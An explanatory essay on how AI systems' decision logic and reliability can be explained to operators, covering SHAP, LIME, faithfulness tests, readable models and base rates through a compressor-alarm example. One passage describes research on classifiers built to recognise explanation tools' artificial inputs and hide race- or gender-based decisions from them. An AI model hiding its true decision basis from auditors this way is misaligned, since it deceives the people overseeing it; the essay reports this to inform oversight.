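# Explaining an AI system's decision logic and reliability to its operators

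## What does an operator need to know about an AI system?

Doctors, pilots, plant technicians and military staff work with AI systems that give advice, raise alarms or carry out actions, and they have to judge whether to accept a system's output. To make that judgement, they need an explanation of the system's logic, meaning how it gets from its inputs to an output, and of its reliability, meaning how often it is right, under what conditions, and whether those conditions hold at the moment. Technical research on explainable AI (XAI) focuses more on logic. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, note that it mainly tries to explain models and their individual outputs.

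The *operator* is the person who uses or supervises an AI system while it is working and can accept, reject or stop its output. Examples include a radiologist using a diagnostic aid and a technician in a control room. The word often has a different meaning in law. The EU's AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines operators as providers, product manufacturers, deployers, authorised representatives, importers and distributors. This includes a hospital that uses a diagnostic system under its own authority, but ordinarily not the radiologist it employs. Industrial guidance uses the word inconsistently. *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, joint advice from the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and several partners, uses "owners and operators" for the companies that run critical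 infrastructure. It uses "operators" alone mostly for the control-room staff who receive the alerts, but occasionally for the companies.

### A compressor and its alarm

A gas plant might use a model to monitor a compressor, the machine that raises the pressure of the gas. Sensors measure the compressor's vibration and temperature, and the model uses the two readings to compute a fault score from 0 to 1. When the score goes above 0.5, an alarm sounds in the control room. CISA and ASD's ACSC list similar uses among their examples of AI in industry, with models that check plant data for early signs of trouble and alert the staff.

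A *model* here is a formula with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters. To train it, developers collect old readings and label each one with what followed, a fault or no fault. A learning algorithm runs the readings through the formula, measures how far the scores lie from the labels, and shifts the parameters to shrink the gap. After many rounds the scores fit the old cases well, and the developers then test the model on cases that played no part in the training. A very simple trained model, with made-up numbers, might look like this:

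z = 0.8 × vibration (mm/s) + 0.05 × temperature (°C) − 8

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The second line converts any number to a score between 0 and 1. With vibration at 4 mm/s and temperature at 80 °C, z is −0.8 and the score is 0.31, so the alarm stays off. If vibration rises to 6 mm/s, z becomes 0.8, the score rises to 0.69, and the alarm sounds. This model has three parameters, but a neural network for the same job could have thousands or millions, too many for anyone to work out its logic by reading them. Even a person who could inspect such a model might learn little from it, as McDermid and colleagues point out, because its structure need not match the features that a human would use.

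People choose the threshold of 0.5 separately from the model. At 0.3, the quieter of the two readings would also have set off the alarm, and the plant would catch more faults but also chase more false alarms. McDermid and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose developers may accept many false detections of pedestrians in order to miss fewer real ones. In a plant, false alarms distract staff and can stop production unnecessarily. Whoever set the threshold chose which error to tolerate more of, and an operator who doesn't know about that choice will have trouble interpreting the alarm.

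The operator can have one of three roles. In the first, the alarm is advice, and the operator looks at the trend, perhaps sends someone to the machine, and decides whether to shut it down. This operator usually has some time and can look at the raw readings. In the second, the system shuts the compressor down by itself while the operator watches and can override it, but the operator may have only seconds to do so. In the third, the system runs everything at an unmanned site, and a remote supervisor, who may have several such sites to look after, gets a call when something goes wrong. The supervisor hasn't been following events, and has to find out what the system has been doing before judging whether it acted correctly. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Concept Paper* sorts aviation AI into levels in much the same way.

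### What the operator asks

An operator needs to know how the system works. Its *decision logic* is the way it gets from its inputs to an output, and it can be explained in general or for one case. For the toy model, the formula is the general explanation, and the explanation for the one alarm is that vibration rose by 2 mm/s while temperature did not change. For a large model, developers usually have to produce the explanation with a separate method after the model has computed its output. This is called a *post hoc explanation*, and its *faithfulness* is how closely it matches what the system computed.

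Operators need to know how well the system performs, which includes both its accuracy and its reliability. *Accuracy* is the share of outputs that are correct on a stated set of cases. *Reliability* is how dependably a system performs correctly under stated conditions over a stated period or number of uses. A model can be 97% accurate on last year's readings and still be unreliable in the plant if those readings came from a compressor running at steady load and operators now start and stop it twice a day. A system's *operational design domain* is the set of conditions its developers designed and tested it for, and a performance figure is of little use without them. Operators also can't tell how likely a particular alarm is to be real from accuracy or reliability alone, because that also depends on the *base rate*, which is how common faults are among all cases.

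An operator needs to know how sure the system is of each output, because scores of 0.69 and 0.98 set off the same alarm. *Confidence* is the system's own estimate of how likely a particular output is to be correct. Operators can read the score as confidence only if they know it is calibrated. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being correct, so about 69% of all alarms at 0.69 should turn out to be faults. Until someone has checked this, the operator knows only that the score is above 0.5, not how likely a fault is.

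Operators need to know whether they can trust an output now. *Integrity* is the assurance that they can, including a timely warning when they cannot. If the temperature sensor sticks at 80 °C, for example, the model keeps computing scores, and they may look normal. Security specialists use the word more narrowly. To them, data integrity and model integrity mean that the data and the model have not been corrupted or altered. Even when both are intact, the output can be unreliable, for instance because the plant has changed its process and the model's training data no longer resemble the incoming data.

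Knowing the answer to one of these questions tells an operator little about the others. An operator who knows only the system's formula, or only its ten-year record, would not notice the stuck sensor. In *What goes into an explanation?*, the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, lists a "rationale explanation", which covers the reasons for a decision, separately from a "safety and performance explanation", which covers accuracy, reliability, security and robustness. By contrast, *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (Zhang, An and colleagues, 2025), a review of 100 articles with user studies, describes a field that uses explainability, interpretability, understandability and transparency more or less interchangeably.

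### Trust and its three bases

The distinction between reliability and logic is older than current AI. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in *Human Factors*, Lee and See ask what guides people's use of an autopilot or a pump controller that is too complex to understand fully. They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that the machine will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. An operator can trust a controller but have no time to switch it on, and one with little confidence in his own manual control is more inclined to leave the job to the machine.

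They divide the information that trust is based on into three kinds, taken from a 1992 study by Lee and Moray. *Performance* is what the automation does, now and in the past. *Process* is how it operates, and whether its algorithms suit the situation. *Purpose* is why its designers built it, and whether the present use falls within what they intended. For the compressor, performance is the record of alarms and faults, process is the formula, and purpose might be that the designers built the system with worn bearings in mind and never considered start-up. Performance corresponds to reliability and process to decision logic, while purpose relates most closely to the operational design domain.

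Some evidence suggests that people distinguish these bases of trust. Lee and Moray had participants run a pasteurisation plant and rate their trust on a scale for each basis. Changes in system performance explained more of the variation in the performance ratings than in the other two, while the presence or absence of a fault affected the process ratings most. One task and a set of questionnaires are weak evidence, but the pattern fits the theory. People also infer one basis from another, taking a good record as a sign of a sound mechanism, and Lee and See argue that trust suffers when such inferences clash with what the operator then sees.

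In other experiments covered by the review, the level of reliability below which trust collapsed was 90%, 70% or 60%, depending on the system and the setting. A small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one, and people kept relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault beforehand. An operator who knows that the compressor model reads high for ten minutes after every start can allow for the error, but a single accuracy figure wouldn't tell her about it.

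Performance, process and purpose describe a system over some stretch of time, though, and a person with an alarm ringing has a question about this minute. Lee and See deal with it under another name. Trust has high *temporal specificity* when it follows moment-to-moment changes in what the automation can do, and high *functional specificity* when it attaches to a particular part or mode. Confidence and integrity are the information that would make such trust possible. (Readers who go to the review should know that "calibration" there means the match between a person's trust and the machine's capability, a different thing from the calibration of scores.)

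### Relying too much and too little

*Overreliance* is accepting the system's output when it is wrong, and *underreliance* is rejecting it when it is right. The older terms, misuse and disuse, have similar meanings. As examples of misuse, Lee and See cite the pilots of an Airbus A320, who did not take over as the autopilot crashed the aircraft, and the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, who let a malfunctioning navigation system carry them off course for 24 hours until the ship ran aground. An example of underreliance is paper mill workers rejecting automatic controllers, which lost the mills the benefit of the technology. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* (2026) raises the same concern about facility managers, who will switch off a system they distrust, however well it did in evaluation.

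*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs. The ICO wants organisations to train staff against both this and "automation-distrust bias", the tendency to rely on them too little. Workload seems to explain automation bias better than gullibility does. In one experiment that Lee and See review, people who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation caught 53.4% of its failures, while those who scored low caught only 18.7%. People whose only task was to monitor the automation detected almost every failure, but people who had other jobs to do alongside a highly reliable system missed many. A repeat with experienced pilots gave the same result.

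The goal is *appropriate reliance*, which means accepting the system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Experimenters can measure this by recording a person's judgement before and after they see the system's advice. *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (2026), a study of people who watch for cyberattacks on drones, uses two such measures. The first is how often people who were initially wrong switch to correct advice, and the second is how often people who were initially right keep their answer despite bad advice. A drop in the second measure is a warning sign of overreliance. Simply measuring agreement with the system would hide this problem, because agreement rises whether people accept more correct advice or more bad advice.

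Under the definition, a decision counts as correct or not depending on whether the output was right, which the operator does not know at the time. An operator who stops the compressor after a careful check and finds nothing wrong with it is counted as having made a mistake, though the decision may have been reasonable. Lee and See acknowledge that it can be sensible to rely on imperfect automation even when you know some outcomes will be bad. They advise designers to aim for appropriate trust rather than greater trust, and by that standard a rise in trust does not prove that an explanation works.

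### What developers need and what operators need

Developers want to know why a model erred so that they can repair it, but operators cannot repair it and want to know whether to stop the machine. EASA therefore distinguishes explainability for developers from explainability for end users, its term for operators. McDermid and colleagues conclude that someone deciding in real time whether to act on an output needs an explanation of that output along with it, and that an explanation of the whole model is useful earlier, before the system is deployed.

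Most existing explanation tools are built from the developer's perspective. The common ones, such as SHAP and LIME, score how much each input contributed to the output. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of AI in factories, judges that data scientists can interpret these scores but people on the factory floor can rarely act on them. CISA and ASD's ACSC call it an open question whether such tools would be adequate in industrial plants.

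The best-known evidence on what users ask about AI systems, as distinct from what the tools deliver, comes from *Questioning the AI* (2020), a set of interviews with 20 designers of AI products at IBM. "Why this output?" ranked near the top of their users' questions and came up for every product. The reason for an output often determines what the user should do next. One designer worked on a supply-chain tool that predicts late deliveries. If the cause is the weather, the user can do nothing, but if it is something small, a phone call may fix it. Likewise, a worn bearing and a loose sensor bracket can produce the same fault score but need different repairs. For *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences* (2021), interviewers asked doctors and research nurses directly which questions an AI must answer to be "useful, effective and trustworthy". One participant's list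 had one question about the output and four that asked why.

Information about performance repeatedly came last in the IBM rankings, which surprised the interviewers. The rankings are weak evidence that operators can do without it, because the informants were designers speaking for users, all at one company, and the low ranking held especially for users without an AI background and for less critical decisions. The designers also objected mostly to the form of the figures. Lay users found a percentage hard to interpret, accuracy on test data could differ from accuracy in use, and a confidence score left people unsure whether to trust the output. Users wanted to know whether the performance was good enough for their task and what kind of mistake to expect.

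CISA and ASD's ACSC say companies using AI in a plant should know the states in which the system can fail to give accurate results, and how many false alarms and missed faults to expect. Companies should also train staff to check the system's output against other evidence, such as a second sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. For a compressor, that could mean sending someone to listen to it.

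## How can a system's decision logic be shown, and is the account true?

Developers can explain a system as a whole or one of its outputs. Phillips, Hahn and colleagues (2021), in *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the American standards institute NIST, similarly distinguish a system's process from its output. They count documentation and information about the training data as part of the process, so developers can explain much of a system by writing down what they did.

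For the compressor model, an account of the whole system would state the type of algorithm, the inputs, the training data, the objective and the alarm threshold. The operator can use it to work out, before any alarm sounds, where the model is likely to go wrong. The list of inputs shows what the model leaves out. If the model receives only vibration and temperature, its score cannot allow for a technician hammering on the casing, so the operator has to. American judges must likewise allow for what is missing from COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that COMPAS does not consider how serious the current crime is, and that many judges may not know this.

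The training data show which situations the model has had no examples of, such as plant start-ups. The objective is what the training rewarded. If the labels came from repair logs, the model learned to predict what technicians wrote down, and faults they didn't log were treated as normal operation. The threshold shows whether the plant chose to tolerate more false alarms or more missed faults. The type of algorithm is probably the least useful item to an operator, though it determines whether anyone can read the logic directly.

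An explanation of a single output helps the operator respond to a current alarm. If vibration raised the score, she can send someone to the bearing first, and if temperature did, she can check the reading against a second sensor. McDermid and colleagues mention a car that hands control back to its driver, who has to understand the demand well enough to take over. They also point out that such explanations describe a model without justifying it. An input has a large weight because that weight gave accurate results in training, and only the people who chose the data and the objective can defend those choices.

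### Models that people can read

The most direct way to show a model's logic is to build a model that people can read. A *rule list* is a series of if-then statements, which the user reads from the top until one applies. Rudin gives an example that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and anyone with more than three prior offences. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. A learning algorithm called CORELS found these rules in data from Florida. It looks for the list with the lowest total when the share of training cases the list gets wrong is added to a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, a further rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to be included.

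A *scoring system* adds up whole-number points. One of Rudin's examples uses five items to estimate the risk of arrest within three years. Two or more prior arrests add a point, for instance, as does being 18 to 24 at release, while being 40 or over subtracts one. A table converts the total into a risk, from 11.9% at −1 to 95.3% at 4. Someone released at 22 with two prior arrests, neither for breaking a local ordinance, scores 2, a risk of 73.1%. Doctors have used hundreds of scoring systems, most of them built by hand, but an algorithm chose the items and points in this one.

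An *additive model* computes a separate contribution from each input and adds them up. The three-parameter formula for the compressor works this way up to its last step. At 6 mm/s and 80 °C, vibration contributes 4.8 and temperature 4.0, and subtracting 8 gives a total of 0.8. More flexible additive models use a curve for each input, so temperature might contribute nothing up to 90 °C and a lot above it. An engineer can check whether each curve makes physical sense.

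In all these models, the same formula explains both the whole model and each output. Both explanations are faithful because the formula is the computation the model performs. The models have to stay small, though, because an operator on a night shift won't read 200 conditions. Rudin criticises older algorithms for producing decision trees with that many when five would have been as accurate.

### Dividing the credit among the inputs

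Suppose the plant replaces the formula with a neural network that nobody can read. *Feature attribution* divides the credit for one of its outputs among the inputs. The best-known method is SHAP. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based it on the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint gain among the players who produced it. Let F be the set of all inputs, S a subset that leaves out input i, and f(S) the score when only the inputs in S are known. The Shapley value of input i is then

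φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S) ]

The sum runs over every subset S without i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the probability that exactly the inputs in S come before i when all the inputs are revealed one at a time in random order. The second bracket is the change in the score when i becomes known in addition to the inputs in S. The Shapley value is therefore the average change that i makes over all possible orders.

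For one alarm, the network gives a score of 0.80. With no inputs known the score is 0.02, with vibration alone it is 0.40, and with temperature alone it is 0.10. Two inputs allow two orders, so each weight is ½:

vibration: ½ × (0.40 − 0.02) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.19 + 0.35 = 0.54

temperature: ½ × (0.10 − 0.02) + ½ × (0.80 − 0.40) = 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24

They add up to 0.78, the whole rise from 0.02 to 0.80. Lundberg and Lee prove that among explanations that add up in this way, only Shapley values also give no credit to a missing input and never reduce an input's credit when the model changes so that the input contributes more.

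The two numbers don't show an engineer how much of each input's effect depends on the other. On its own, vibration raises the score by 0.38 and temperature by 0.08. Another 0.32 is added only when both readings are high, and the formula credits half of it to each input. Temperature's 0.24 therefore includes 0.16 from the combination, but the display would look the same for a model in which heat alone added 0.24.

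The network cannot run without a value for every input, so SHAP software usually fills in an unknown input with values from a set of past records, called the background, and averages the scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of these methods by Sarpong and Commey (2026), describes two ways to choose those values. A missing temperature can be taken from any past record, or only from records with similar vibration. The results agree if the inputs are independent of each other, but in a compressor heat and vibration tend to rise together, so the two ways can divide the credit differently. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method makes such assumptions, and want researchers to report them with the result.

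LIME generates many artificial inputs near the actual one, runs them through the model, and fits a linear formula to the scores, giving the most weight to the nearest inputs. The formula's coefficients are the explanation. For the three-parameter formula at 6 mm/s and 80 °C, using only very near inputs, they would show the score rising by about 0.17 for each extra mm/s and 0.01 for each extra degree. These are slopes, while Shapley values are shares of a total, so an operator should not compare the two sets of numbers. Lundberg and Lee showed that a LIME-type regression can also produce Shapley values if the artificial inputs are given a particular set of weights, which the usual version of LIME does not use.

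### What 0.54 and 0.24 do not show

Vibration's 0.54 is its contribution to the score, not a 54% chance of a fault. The full 0.80 can be read as a probability only if someone has checked that the score is calibrated. Operators also can't tell from these numbers whether the alarm is correct, because SHAP would attribute the same 0.24 to temperature if the temperature sensor were stuck at a high reading.

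Attributions describe what moved the score, but they don't show cause either. If heat and vibration moved it, a worn bearing may have produced both. Sarpong and Commey write that most attribution methods measure associations, which become causal only under assumptions that are rarely stated and even more rarely true.

The numbers may not even show how the score would respond to a change in an input. A positive value need not mean that the score rises with the input. For example, a network might give its highest score when vibration is 6 mm/s and a lower one at 8, because most of the training cases at 8 came from sensor tests. Vibration at 6 would still receive a large positive value, because the score there is far above the baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general result of this kind. It covers SHAP and every other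 method whose values add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and which treats an input in isolation when the model has no interactions. For models as flexible as ordinary neural networks, a user of such a method cannot in general do better than random guessing at whether the output rises or falls with an input, or whether it responds at all.

The theorem concerns what the values guarantee across all models of that flexibility, so SHAP can still be useful for particular models. The methods do work for linear models, for example. But people do make this mistake in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that treated Shapley values near zero as proof that certain eligibility rules had no effect on survival. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model many times with the input changed and looking at the scores. In the control room, a button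 that recomputes the score with the temperature at 60 °C would do this.

### Counterfactuals, past cases and concepts

A *counterfactual explanation* gives the smallest change to the input that would have reversed the output. With the three-parameter formula, the alarm at 6 mm/s and 80 °C would not have sounded if vibration had been just under 5 mm/s, or if the temperature had been just under 64 °C. Anyone can check such a statement by running the changed input through the model. Choosing a counterfactual is harder, because whether 1 mm/s is a smaller change than 16 °C depends on how the developer weighs the units. Rudin objects that the smallest change also differs from person to person, and may depend on facts outside the database. Acting on a counterfactual can also be dangerous in a plant, because cooling the compressor to 63 °C would silence the alarm but leave the bearing worn.

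The system can also show *similar past cases*. For the compressor, these might be the three past alarms with the closest readings and what the technicians found each time. Such cases are easy to understand, but if a separate search picks them afterwards, they may have had nothing to do with the score. Rudin describes image classifiers that avoid this problem by showing the examples they used to classify the image. During training, the network picks out parts of training images as prototypes, such as the head of a clay-coloured sparrow. It classifies a new photograph by measuring how closely parts of the photograph resemble the prototypes and adding up the weighted similarities.

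*Concept-based explanations* use terms people use, such as "bearing wear" or "loose mounting", instead of raw readings. One approach looks for such concepts inside a finished network. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) warn in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* that finding a concept there shows only that the information is present, not that the network uses it. The alternative is a *concept bottleneck model*, which first computes a value for each concept from the input and then computes the output from those values. Developers need training cases labelled with the concepts as well as the outcome, so someone would have to mark which of the old compressor records involved loose mountings. Since no list of concepts covers everything, some newer designs add an unlabelled channel for the remaining information. This helps the model, but part of the output then has no readable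 explanation.

### Testing whether an explanation is faithful

Phillips and colleagues distinguish the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A model can raise a correct alarm but explain it falsely. It can also raise a false alarm and explain it accurately, which is valuable because the operator may then trace the alarm to a fault such as a loose sensor bracket.

An explanation can also match a model's outputs and still be wrong about which inputs the model uses. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple formula to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the formula, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may well not depend on race, except through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

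In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested *saliency maps*, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered to an image classifier. If a map shows what a network has learned, it should change when the network loses that learning. In the first test, the researchers replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and recomputed the maps at each step. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised over 95% of them, although it could only guess on new images. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

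Two methods passed the test: the plain gradient, which measures how strongly the score responds to a small change in each pixel, and GradCAM, which works from a late layer of the network. Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed, producing almost the same maps even when every weight was random. Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. Its positive and negative values became scrambled almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the photograph stayed visible, so a person looking at the map would have noticed little change. Some of the maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that involves no trained model. A radiologist could easily take such a map for evidence, because she would also look at the edges in a scan. Passing the test doesn't prove much, because a map can depend on the weights and still misrepresent what they do.

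LIME and SHAP have a different weakness that comes from their artificial inputs. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2019), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built classifiers that decided purely by race or gender on real records but switched to a harmless feature on records that looked artificial. They used data on 6,172 defendants, 1,994 communities and 1,000 loan applicants. LIME ranked the harmless feature as most important for every test case in the first two datasets and for 91% in the third. SHAP was fooled in 84%, 100% and 85% of cases. It did better when the classifier used two harmless features, and the classifiers built to fool it matched the original biased decisions on only 75% to 91% of test cases. A supplier of compressor software has little reason to cheat like this, but the artificial inputs may still pair a vibration of 6 mm/s with a temperature of 20 °C, which never occurs in the plant.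 The network's score for that pair is little more than a guess, and it goes into the explanation.

### When explanations disagree

Explanation methods often disagree about the same output, so an operator cannot count on one to confirm another. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han and colleagues, 2022) found this when it compared six methods on four data sets. For a classifier of news articles, most pairs of methods put fewer than a tenth of the top words in the same position. On images, LIME and SHAP agreed closely when they scored whole patches (a rank correlation of 0.90), but two gradient methods that scored single pixels showed almost no agreement (0.001). Of 25 data scientists interviewed, 21 had met such disagreements in their work. In a follow-up study, 86% of responses showed either an arbitrary rule for settling them, such as choosing a favourite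 method, or no idea how to do it. A technician responding to an alarm is probably even less able to settle them.

The same method can give different explanations for the same decision. With 20 sensors, calculating the exact Shapley value of one input requires more than 500,000 subsets, so the software uses samples instead. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same model and case with different samples of 100 background records. In one example, a model refused a loan with high confidence. The main reasons were the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, the checking account and credit history in the second. Such changes were common across data sets and types of model. One way of choosing the background records made the runs agree better, but its explanations could differ sharply from those computed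 with all the training records, so agreement between runs does not guarantee that an explanation is faithful. More computing helps but takes time. One set-up took about 24 hours to explain 9,000 cases on a graphics processor, or roughly ten seconds a case, which is a long time for an operator who has only seconds to override a shutdown.

Two explanations that disagree may both be right, because two models can reach the same answer in different ways. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (2026) finds that SHAP can give different explanations for different types of model even when their predictions are the same. In a plant, the reasons on the screen may therefore change after a software update even though the alarms do not.

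*XALIGN* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement between methods as a sign that the result does not come from a quirk of one technique, and disagreement as a reason to look more closely before acting. It adds that agreement does not prove the model has learned a correct or causal relationship. The methods also share some assumptions, so they can all be wrong together.

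### How researchers measure faithfulness now

Current measures mostly compare the explanation with what the model does when someone changes or removes inputs. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) analyses three of them. One, *infidelity*, is the average squared gap between the change an explanation predicts and the change that occurs. The compressor gives a simplified example. If vibration accounted for 0.54 of the score, removing it should lower the score from 0.80 to 0.26. The score actually falls to 0.10, a gap of 0.16, because the part that depended on both readings also disappears.

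The other two measures apply to explanations that pick out the most important inputs. *Sufficiency* is the drop in the score when only those inputs remain, and a small drop is good. *Comprehensiveness* is the drop when those inputs are taken away, and a large drop is good. Shanklin and colleagues prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite order. Suppose the compressor has a second vibration sensor that duplicates the first, so that either is as good as both. One explanation picks out the first vibration sensor, and another picks out temperature:

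| Input picked out | Score with it alone | Score without it | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First vibration sensor | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| Temperature | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |

Vibration is the better explanation when measured by sufficiency, but temperature is better when measured by comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the idea of faithfulness is incomplete until someone decides what the explanation claims and which comparisons matter for its use. An operator who suspects that the first vibration sensor has failed needs the comparison used for comprehensiveness, which is between the scores with and without that sensor. The score is still 0.80 without it, so its failure cannot account for the alarm.

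The results for SHAP depend on the test too. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) builds a predictor from each method's explanations and measures how well it reproduces the original model. SHAP came first of four methods and LIME last, partly because LIME's values had the wrong scale. This kind of test is limited because a predictor can match the outputs while using the wrong inputs, as the ProPublica case shows. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) strengthens 116 features inside a model, one by one, and compares the effects with SHAP's values. The correlation was about 0.26 for the size of the effects and close to zero for their direction. That fits the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, although internal features are a harder case than two sensor readings. On this evidence, an operator can use SHAP as a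 hint about where to look first, but not to predict what a change will do.

A test in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026) comes closer to what an operator needs. An evaluator uses the explanation to predict how the model will behave in situations the explanation did not cover. The benchmark has 41 scenarios with questions such as "why" and "what if". An explanation that makes a few simple claims is easier to confirm than one that describes a whole strategy, so the researchers also score how informative each explanation is.

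### Should people use readable models instead?

Rudin thinks people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. If an explanation matched the opaque model perfectly, it would be the model, and nobody would need the original. Any simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere. If it is right 90% of the time, the user does not know which tenth of cases it gets wrong. When something goes wrong, people have to check both the model and the explanation. A readable model also makes it easier to bring in outside information, since a judge or an operator can see which factors it already includes. Small models also reduce the chance of data-entry errors. COMPAS uses more than 130 items, so if people mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms contain an error.

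Rudin calls the trade-off between readability and accuracy a myth, at least for data with meaningful columns such as age or temperature. The usual view is that readable models are less accurate, and Lundberg and Lee, for example, introduce SHAP with the remark that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern data sets. On the Florida data, however, the three-rule list does about as well as COMPAS. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1%, and the larger gains came from understanding the results and repairing the data. When the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest for explaining black boxes, an additive model did as well as the opaque ones and won a prize.

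Rudin also expects this because a limited set of data usually fits many different models about equally well, and if that group is large and varied, it probably includes a simple one. The argument is plausible but guarantees nothing for a particular problem, and Rudin admits that finding the simple model can take a lot of computing and expert time. Her examples also come from her own field, and others may have met different cases. A plant can have both kinds of model built and compare them on the same test records, even if the general question remains unsettled. Rudin suggests that sellers of opaque models should have to report the accuracy of a readable alternative. It seems reasonable for a buyer to demand this for a compressor with a handful of meaningful readings.

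Images and text are harder, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. A vibration waveform sampled thousands of times a second poses the same problem, unless engineers first reduce it to a few meaningful quantities. For images, Rudin suggests prototype networks, which show which parts of two pictures they treat as alike. Those built so far were about as accurate as the networks they were based on, though harder to train. A user may still have to guess whether the network matched the parts by shape or by colour.

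Rudin's paper had no comparable example for text. Madsen and colleagues, at the company Guide Labs, have since built Steerling-8B, a language model with eight billion parameters and a concept layer just before the output. They automatically labelled over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) with some 33,000 concepts. The contributions of the concepts and of an unlabelled channel add up exactly to the model's score for each token. Its average benchmark result is within about 10% of similar-sized open models that used 2 to 16 times as much computing. In smaller trial models, the loss in performance from the concept layer did not grow with model size. These results are good evidence that language models can be readable without being much weaker, but eight billion parameters is small by current standards, and applying the results to the largest models is an extrapolation. Even though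 the sums are exact, a concept's label may not match what the model uses the concept for. Most language models have no such layer, and their users often rely on the model's written reasoning, which may not match its computation either.

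## What do accuracy figures say about a single alarm?

A supplier can truthfully call its compressor model 98% accurate even if more than nine in ten of its alarms are false. The 98% is the share of all days that the model classifies correctly, and on almost all days nothing is wrong with the machine. When an alarm rings, an operator wants to know what share of alarms are real, which depends heavily on the base rate, meaning how often the machine has a fault.

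### The four outcomes

On any day the compressor either has a fault or doesn't, and the alarm either sounds or doesn't. A *hit* is an alarm when there is a fault, and a *miss* is a fault without an alarm. A *false alarm* is an alarm when there is no fault, and a *correct rejection* is silence when nothing is wrong. Suppose the plant has records of 10,000 machine-days, with a fault on 20 of them:

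| | Fault | No fault | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 19 hits | 200 false alarms | 219 |
| Silence | 1 miss | 9,780 correct rejections | 9,781 |
| Total | 20 | 9,980 | 10,000 |

Suppliers usually report rates that they calculate down the columns:

sensitivity = hits / (hits + misses) = 19 / 20 = 95%

false-alarm rate = false alarms / (false alarms + correct rejections) = 200 / 9,980 = 2%

Medical papers often give the *specificity* instead, which is 100% minus the false-alarm rate, or 98% here. But the operator doesn't know which column she is in. She knows only whether the alarm has sounded, so she needs the rates along the rows:

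predictive value of an alarm = hits / (hits + false alarms) = 19 / 219 = 9%

predictive value of silence = correct rejections / (correct rejections + misses) = 9,780 / 9,781 = 99.99%

Accuracy counts both correct alarms and correct non-alarms, so it is (19 + 9,780) / 10,000, or 98%. A system that never raised an alarm would score 99.8% and miss every fault. The false-alarm rate is also easy to misread, because "2% false alarms" can be taken to mean that 98% of alarms are real.

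Only 9% are real because days without a fault outnumber days with one by 499 to 1, and 2% of a very large number is more than 95% of a very small one. With base rate b, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f, the general formula is

predictive value of an alarm = s × b / [s × b + f × (1 − b)]

If the same model monitored a worn-out compressor with faults on 2% of days, 49% of its alarms would be real. If the supplier tested it on records in which half the cases were faults, 98% of its alarms would be real. The supplier could honestly report that result even though only 9% of the alarms at the plant would be real.

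An alarm that is usually false can still be useful. When this alarm sounds, the chance of a fault is about 9%, up from 0.2%. That is a good reason to send someone to listen to the bearing, but probably not to stop the compressor.

### Moving the threshold

With more made-up numbers for the same 10,000 days, the trade between missed faults and false alarms might look like this:

| Threshold | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Alarms that are real | Accuracy |
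|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 20 | 0 | 600 | 3% | 94.0% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 1 | 200 | 9% | 98.0% |
| 0.9 | 14 | 6 | 40 | 26% | 99.5% |
| No alarms at all | 0 | 20 | 0 | – | 99.8% |

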